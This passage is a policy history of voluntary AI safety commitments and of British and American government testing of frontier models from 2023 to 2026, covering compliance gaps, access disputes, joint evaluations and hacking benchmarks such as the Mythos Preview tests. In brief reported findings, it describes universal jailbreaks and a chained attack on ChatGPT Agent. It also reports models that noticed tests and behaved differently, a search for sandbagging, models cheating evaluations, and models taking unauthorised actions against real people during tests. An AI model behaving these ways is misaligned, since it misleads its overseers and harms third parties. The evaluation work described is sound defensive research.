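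The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found just after the deadline that ten of the original 16 companies had failed to publicly fulfil some part of the promise. It gave six of the ten an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites the Midas Project's tracker and classes four of the ten as having partly complied and six as having fallen short.

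Four more companies have since signed: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published frameworks, according to an updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

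Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies. However, Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies with the most powerful models give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The office may therefore have an unpublished framework from Mistral.

A published framework may also leave out much of what the company promised at Seoul. All the signatories had agreed to set risk thresholds, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 frameworks. Nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

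In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same 12 documents much more harshly. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, and scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not very surprising, since the criteria come from industries with decades of experience. But companies could have done much better by copying one another, because a framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would score 54%.

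Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards without any company breaking its own policy. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The UK institute has also compared frameworks but did not score them.

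Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, revised it three times by the end of May, and has since reached version 3.4. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, but Stelling and colleagues had already found some commitments weakening without clear justification.

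The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge. It has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its graders share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a reason to discount Mistral's grade, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised.

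### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken promise concerned a late safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, Google's name for a system card. A senior product manager told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a card at the full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already made the model available to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

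Google told Fortune (2025) in early April that the model had gone through testing before release. It published a model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. A 17-page update on April 28 described specific tests and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google did not answer direct questions about whether the UK institute had taken part.

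On August 29, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter from 60 members of both houses of Parliament, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with dates (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

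Google replied that it was fulfilling its "public commitments" and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It told TIME that the outside testers included the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. UK AISI had received the model only after its public release.

Google can reasonably defend its timing, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a date for a safety report, and Google did eventually publish one. It also had not promised in either text to give the UK institute a model before release. Under the Seoul text, Google's home government is the American one, although DeepMind is based in London.

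Google's silence about who tested the model is harder to defend. Google had promised to explain how governments were involved in assessing its models, but for five months it did not do so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when journalists asked. PauseAI similarly accuses Google of violating only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but of explicitly violating its promise to explain the role of outsiders.

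Google faced no penalty. But the public learned from reporters and campaigners which outsiders had tested the model, and that hundreds of millions of people could use it before the British government's testers had it. No enforcement procedure in the promises helped bring this out.

Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI released a tool called Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days late. xAI had not published one for Grok 4 by the end of August, at least a month after the model's release. OpenAI also decided not to publish a report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul promises apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and each company decides which of its models qualify. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was close by.

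### Did the promises lead to laws or delay them?

Supporters of voluntary promises can argue that such promises give lawmakers something to copy, and the history of safety frameworks fits that account fairly well. METR proposed the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to do the same. The EU's code of practice then included a similar requirement, with measurable levels of risk. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

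The promises were not the only cause of these laws. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of the promises, so at most they influenced the Act's details. The companies' recent behaviour also suggests that they respond more to legal duties than to promises. The Future of Life Institute found that five of them, including xAI and Meta, published fuller frameworks or updated existing ones as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

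Critics worry that a promise lets a government put off legislation. The White House seemed aware of this in 2023. It called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, said it would pursue legislation, and had companies agree that the promises would last until regulations replaced them. But that clause set no date for a law, and three years later the federal government still relies on voluntary testing. Nobody formally withdrew the promises, even after President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded.

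Britain offers some direct evidence for the critics. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department in May 2024 when it would seek mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called them a historic first. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after that summer's election, had said during the campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the government had delayed its plans for regulation, according to TIME, which attributes the delay to a wish to align with the Trump administration. The promises may therefore have made the delay easier without causing it.

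There is stronger evidence that the promises shaped laws than that they prevented any. But the European Union and California passed those laws, while the British and US federal governments, which did the most to obtain the promises, still rely on companies' consent.

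## The first government access to unreleased models, 2023 and 2024

When Britain and the United States began testing AI models before release, they relied on private promises and signed memoranda. Britain obtained its promises first and had a much larger budget, while the United States was home to most of the companies. For almost 15 months, a US order also required developers to report the results of their own safety tests, the only legal duty either government imposed.

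### How the two governments founded their institutes

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. Sunak persuaded each of them to let his government test their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The government gave the job to a task force it had created a month earlier and modelled on its Covid vaccine unit. The task force had almost no one who could test the models. Ian Hogarth, who became its chair in June, recalls in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* that the technology department had one AI researcher at the time.

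In November 2023 Sunak turned the task force into the UK institute, with £100 million of public money. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board.

The US centre started more slowly. A former staff member told Lawfare that the government decided in October 2023 to create it, announced it in early November and established it the following February. Elizabeth Kelly became its director, and its early recruits included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped invent a widely used method of training models on human feedback. TIME put the British budget at around ten times the American budget, and described the US centre's offices in Maryland and Colorado as mouldy.

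Neither body could make a company hand over a model or delay a release. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that the UK institute "lacks the power to impose decisions on governments or companies". The British government also had little jurisdiction over the companies that mattered most. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The US centre was part of NIST, which develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI. In October 2024 President Biden told the centre to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations, but he gave it no new power over developers.

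### What "early or priority access" meant

In June 2023 Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies, but not the technical details. TIME reports that a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the phrase meant.

The government first asked for the model weights. With these, testers could have examined a model's internal workings and run it on secure government computers to ask it about classified subjects such as nuclear secrets. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable intellectual property, which they had spent millions of dollars protecting from theft. They also feared that if they gave the weights to one government, others would ask for them, including undemocratic ones. The British side dropped the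 request once it was clear that its planned tests would work through a chat interface. Officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

Testing on the companies' own computers also meant that company staff might watch. Some researchers worried that a developer who knew the tests could adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models.

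Testers used stand-ins for the most sensitive questions. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a tester can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed advice on it could also do so for a dangerous one. This is a much closer substitute than the television spoilers that NIST used in its public exercise. It works as a test of knowledge but reveals little about safeguards, since a model may help with the harmless virus and refuse to discuss the dangerous one.

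Britain therefore got the access that burdened the companies least. This roughly matches Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model, in which companies facing no prospect of a law agree only to undemanding terms.

### Britain's difficulty in getting models early

By February 2024 the companies wanted the institute to work faster, and to tell them how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Gale (2024) in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. No public document set a timetable for the tests or a consequence for failing them, whereas a regulator's powers and deadlines are normally written down.

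In spring 2024, Politico reported that most of the major developers had not provided the early access they had promised. Outsiders could not easily judge the report because accounts of the promise differ. TIME traces it to three chief executives in Downing Street in May 2023. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having made it before the Bletchley summit. Ministers spoke of an agreement made at Bletchley, but the summit's published statement contains no such promise.

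On April 17, 2024, Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons technology committee, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had had access to the new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied that the institute was testing models before and after release, but that she could not say which ones because this was "highly commercially sensitive information". She added that the government expected "relevant action" where the institute found risks. The exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024).

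The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee returned to the subject in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published in May 2024. It praised the institute's staff but said the reported trouble over access was, if accurate, "a major concern". It asked the government to list the models it had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether any developer had changed a model as a result or declined to do so. The committee also wanted the government to name any company that had refused access and give its reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. With this information, Parliament could have held both the institute and the companies to account. But in January 2025 TIME found that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, still often did not disclose its results or whether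 companies had acted on them.

The institute gave a more positive account in May 2024. Hogarth wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies and confirmed one test of a frontier model before release, without naming the model. It may have been Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people told TIME that the institute had tested that model before its launch, and two of them said the test found no significant risks beyond those already known.

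Access then improved. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024 and shared the results with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute tested an upgraded version that autumn, and then OpenAI's o1. Including Gemini Ultra, it had tested at least four models before their release by the end of 2024. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, but the public does not know how many of the others it tested before release.

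### The American agreements of August 2024

On August 29, 2024, the US centre announced that it had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each sets up a framework for the centre to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The centre and the companies would also research together how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and the centre planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the UK institute.

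NIST announced the agreements without publishing their text. Its announcement does not define "major model" or give a minimum period for testing. It also leaves out whether the centre would receive versions with the safeguards removed, whether a company could object to publication, and how long the agreements would last. Each of these terms affects how much a tester can learn.

NIST does not mention a penalty for breaking the agreements or a procedure for leaving them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* described them as not legally binding, which is usual for a memorandum of understanding. Either side could presumably have left without breaking a law, though the company would have risked some embarrassment. Neither did, and the agreements stayed in place under the next president. By May 2026 both companies had renegotiated them to suit the Trump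 administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the collaboration would use the centre's "wide expertise" to test models before widespread deployment. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped it would offer a framework "that the rest of the world can build on", according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024). Companies that expect some kind of rules have good reason to prefer ones they helped design.

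In the same week as the announcement, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have penalized developers who neglected safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. The timing doesn't prove that the bill influenced the agreements, and companies had been discussing tests with the government for much longer.

Kelly said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with her centre. But only two of them signed agreements in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI did not sign comparable ones until 2026.

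### A joint test, step by step

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024. They published their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), four weeks later. Each institute ran its own tests, and they helped each other with methods and interpreting the results. In a blog post quoted by MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the UK institute called these "separate but complementary tests".

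The report gives the length of access only as "a limited period". In that time, staff first ran draft tests on practice tasks and checked the results for faults in the tests that might have held the model back. They adjusted the instructions and software, then ran the full set. This preparation matters because a badly built test makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and a list of tools. The model reasoned in writing and proposed an action, such as running a command. The software carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent the full record back to the model. This repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of time.

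The testers compared the model with three that were already public: the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a new model is no better at a dangerous task than one already on sale, its release probably adds little risk. The testers had tuned their software mainly for the two Claude models. This made them less likely to miss a real advance, but a small lead over an OpenAI model might reflect the tuning.

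To test the model's biology skills, the US centre used five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. These contained 1,166 questions. In two categories, DNA and protein sequences and cloning, the model could also write and run programs with specialised biology software. The model did slightly better than human experts on sequences and about as well as they did at reading tables, but significantly worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. The software had no clear effect on cloning but helped a good deal with sequences, so a test without tools would have understated what an ordinary user could do.

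The US centre acknowledged that none of these questions were about biological weapons, and that good answers to multiple-choice questions are only a preliminary sign of whether a model can help someone in a real laboratory. The UK institute also tested biology but withheld its findings.

Both bodies tested hacking with challenges in which the model had to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. The UK institute used 47 challenges. It had 32 of them built privately, partly to keep the answers out of the model's training data. Its experts graded each challenge by the skill level needed, such as "apprentice", which means one to three years of professional experience. The US centre used 40 challenges from public competitions.

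| Challenges | Number | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, technical non-expert level | 29 | 90% | 82% |
| UK, apprentice level | 14 | 36% | 29% |
| US, public competitions | 40 | 32.5% | 35% |

A challenge counts as solved in these percentages if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This scoring method suits hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and can keep trying. It produces much higher scores than a single attempt would. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

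The differences are smaller than they look. At apprentice level, the new model led by one challenge, solving five of 14 (36%) against four (29%). In the American test it was one challenge behind. The clearest gain was in exploiting known kinds of weakness at the easiest level, where the new model solved 82% of 17 challenges and the June version solved 59%. Every model failed three challenges that the experts had rated at practitioner level (three to ten years' experience) or above.

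The UK institute also had people step in when the model got stuck. They might describe the weakness to it and see whether it could then carry out the attack, or correct one step and let it continue. This measures how much human help the model needs, which an automatic score can't show.

TIME reported that the upgraded model did better on software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research than any other model the two bodies had tested. They also found that people could "routinely" get round its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

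US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to treat their findings as a judgement on whether the model was safe or fit for release. They had tested an early version in a few areas, and an updated version might behave differently. They had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a determined user with more money and time might get better results from the model.

The test gave both governments a detailed picture of a new model, though the scores are now only of historical interest. The public evidence shows no effect on the model's release. The two bodies gave Anthropic their initial findings before release, so the company had a chance to act on them. In describing their method, they mention no change to the model, its safeguards or its launch date, but Anthropic may have made changes and kept them private.

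The two bodies repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, released on December 5, 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Within four months of the August agreements, the US centre had tested a model from each company that signed them.

### The order that required reports

Companies could refuse all of these tests, but for part of the same period US law required the largest developers to tell the government about tests they ran themselves. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring these reports. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

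The duty applied to anyone developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", which broadly meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the secretary set a more precise definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Running constantly at that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold.

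Developers had to report three things:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

NIST was to write guidance on the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself.

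The only step in testing that the order made compulsory was reporting to the government. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company that had run no tests had no results to report. The order did not give officials the right to test a model, require anyone to publish the reports, or let the government block a release. However, it applied even to companies that had signed nothing, and it covered training and security as well as finished models. The government could therefore learn about a company's training plans, which a voluntary test of one finished model would not reveal.

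The House of Commons committee overlooked section 4.2 of the order when it summarised the American approach as placing requirements only on federal bodies and relying on voluntary commitments from developers.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the compulsory part of the American system within 15 months of its start. He could do this alone, whereas repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress. The voluntary agreements were weaker but lasted, because the companies and the new administration both had reasons to keep them.

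### Criticism of testing by consent

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its criticism in May 2024, after speaking to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluation or on safety in other industries. Some of its objections apply to any model test, voluntary or not. A developer can train a model on the test questions. A laboratory test also captures only part of a model's risks, because they depend on the product someone builds with the model and on who uses that product.

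Critics also objected that testing depended on the companies' consent. Testers usually had to send prompts through the company's interface and could not inspect the training data. They also had no assurance that the company would sell the same model they had tested, which the Ada Lovelace Institute called a "bait-and-switch" risk. The joint report on Claude acknowledged a milder version of this problem, warning that an updated model might give different results. Many evaluators told the researchers that current tests served companies' interests better than the public's.

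The researchers' main complaint was that the UK institute could neither stop a release nor attach conditions to it, whereas a regulator has the final say over medicines. They wanted laws that would let the institute compel access to models, training data and documents, and let it and other regulators block unsafe products. They argued that Britain could make access a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people. They expected such a system to cost more than £100 million a year, perhaps paid for by an industry levy.

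The Ada Lovelace Institute went too far in arguing that testing is meaningful only with the power to approve products. The American agency that runs crash tests influences carmakers without that power, but it doesn't need their consent to test a car, whereas the UK institute needed a company's consent to test an unreleased model. The argument for a right of access is therefore stronger than the argument for a veto. It is also uncertain how much leverage the British market would provide. A company that disliked the terms could delay its launch in Britain, and ministers were reluctant to risk that because they hoped AI would help a struggling economy.

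Depending on companies for access can also affect how testers behave, even when the companies refuse nothing. TIME reports that British officials thought it far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to antagonise them and risk losing access. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". An institute in that position has a reason to ask for less and to publish cautiously. There is no public evidence that the institute softened a finding, and its report on Claude was blunt about the safeguards. But it published that report when Anthropic's model was already on sale, and outsiders can't examine the results it withheld.

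### What the institutes said they gained

The institutes defended cooperation by saying it let them start quickly and learn from the people who knew the models best. Hogarth described the UK institute as a "startup inside the government". It went from one researcher in the department to more than 30 in less than a year, and it tested unreleased models while other governments were still preparing laws. The EU's AI Act was due to take effect in stages up to mid-2026. A British law would have needed time in Parliament, and the government would have had to decide what to require before it had anyone who knew how to test a model.

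The institute's leaders also pointed to the quality of its work. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes three kinds of test: automated sets of hundreds of questions, long sessions in which experts on a threat probe a model, and controlled trials that measure whether novices do better at a potentially harmful task with AI than without it. By November 2024 the institute could run several testing exercises at once. It had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and some leading developers had adopted it. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, told Perrigo that the institute was the best single place to have a model evaluated across a range of frontier risks, which, if true, gave companies a practical reason to return.

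This is a good reason to start with voluntary tests, but a less convincing one to continue with them indefinitely. The tests were also limited in depth. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that some experiments could be done only inside the companies, at least with the access the institute had then. The institute lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine model weights even if a company had offered them. He said it would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

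The institute's leaders did not present its reliance on developers' goodwill as permanent. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and planned to give the institute a basis in law. Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan as a critical step towards "the power and independence" the institute needed. In October 2025 a minister, asked about making model testing mandatory, still described the institute's work as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

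## The British and American institutes turn to security, January 2025 to May 2026

In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and told them to concentrate on threats to national security. Neither institute gained a legal right to test models, but both got deeper access to the leading ones. In May 2026 three American developers that had not signed agreements in 2024 signed them.

### What changed with the names

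Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, days after the Paris summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

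The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not change, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Its published tests mostly support them, since the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 covered biology, hacking, software engineering and safeguards. But the government had now excluded from the institute's work the kind of fault that Singapore's testers had found in several languages a few months earlier. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms.

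Ten days after the renaming, ministers told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". They also wanted it to consider dangers from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute kept some broader interests and went on to study political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

On the day it renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and said it wanted similar agreements with other leading AI companies. The government was now seeking a partnership with a company whose models it tested, which gave officials another reason to stay on good terms with that company.

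The American change went further. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. The centre was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

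The mandate also required the centre to evaluate the AI of "adversary" countries for hidden back doors and foreign influence, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre therefore both tests American models and defends their makers' interests abroad. It might argue against a foreign government's plan to make testing compulsory.

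Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie is closer on the tests, because hacking and biology were also central in 2024, but Carvao is closer on their purpose. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the institute had also worked on watermarks to identify AI-generated content under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly. The new mandate does not mention watermarks.

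The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to the 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What Britain published after two years of testing

Until late 2025, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on research into more than 30 systems. The table gives results for the best models at each date.

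| Ability tested | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved |
| Length of hacking task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long an expert would need | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
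| Simplified steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% success |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the experts' score (2022) | 60% above the experts' score |

The biology questions were hard enough that people with doctorates or similar experience scored only 38%, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%.

The institute also tested whether AI helps beginners, which the multiple-choice questions of 2024 could not show. It asked people without scientific training to write a plan for a laboratory experiment with a virus. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about one in three of the AI group would have.

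A good written plan may still fail in the laboratory. The institute reported that beginners using AI could succeed at hard tasks there, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker evidence, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

Testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. Such a jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. Simple, widely known methods still worked on other recent systems, and safeguards were often much weaker outside biology.

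More capable models were not necessarily better protected. In data from the public competition the institute had run with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that the effort a company put into its defences mattered most.

The institute does not identify any company or model in these comparisons because it wanted to show trends rather than rank developers. Customers choosing between two chatbots therefore cannot learn which one's safeguards were broken in ten minutes. The government knew which companies had neglected their safeguards, and the companies presumably knew too, but the public could not put pressure on them.

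The institute also warned that it might be underestimating what models can do, because it often could not train them further and did not always build the best possible software around them. When its staff spent two weeks improving a leading model's instructions and tools, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute searched the written reasoning in more than 2,700 records of past tests for plans to do this and found none, although a few models noticed the test and behaved differently. This method would miss any plan that did not appear in the written reasoning. Models can also cheat, as UK AISI reported in July 2026 that frontier models had done in its evaluations, and so score well without the skill a test is supposed to measure.

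### The tests of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release because of its hacking ability. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the announcement divided opinion and governments wanted an independent check. The UK institute already had early access and had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors.

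In 2024 every model in the joint British and American test had failed the three hacking challenges rated at practitioner level or above. Mythos Preview solved expert-level challenges 73% of the time, UK AISI reported that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack involves many steps across several computers, so the institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process.

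The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would do against good defences. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

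A month later the institute tested a newer version, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did well that spring. In *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Digital Watch takes this as further evidence that several developers' models were getting better at hacking at about the same time.

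In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace too, although it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

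This time the institute named the model and its maker, and it published while the results still mattered. This was easier than revealing a damaging secret, because Anthropic had already announced that the model was unusually good at hacking. The test still gave the public three things that a company's own announcement could not: confirmation that the ability was real, measurements of it, and a description of the conditions under which nobody had yet tested it.

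In August 2026 the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute changed its testing procedures as a result.

UK AISI did all this without the AI bill that Labour had promised and then delayed. In 2026 it still needed a company's consent to test an unreleased model. By then it said it had more than 100 technical staff and a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. This made it a more useful partner for companies as a British AI law became less likely.

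### Flaws that government testers found and companies fixed

The clearest public evidence that these tests changed anything came from the companies. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses the British and American institutes had found in its products and what it had done about them.

The US centre found two previously unreported security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. Its staff at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a method of misleading the AI, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of learning about it, according to its *Working with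 US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

The centre had seen the product before its release in July, but it did this testing on the released version, so people were already using a product with these flaws. A longer test before release might have caught them sooner, although the centre used its early access to learn how the system worked, which probably helped its later testing.

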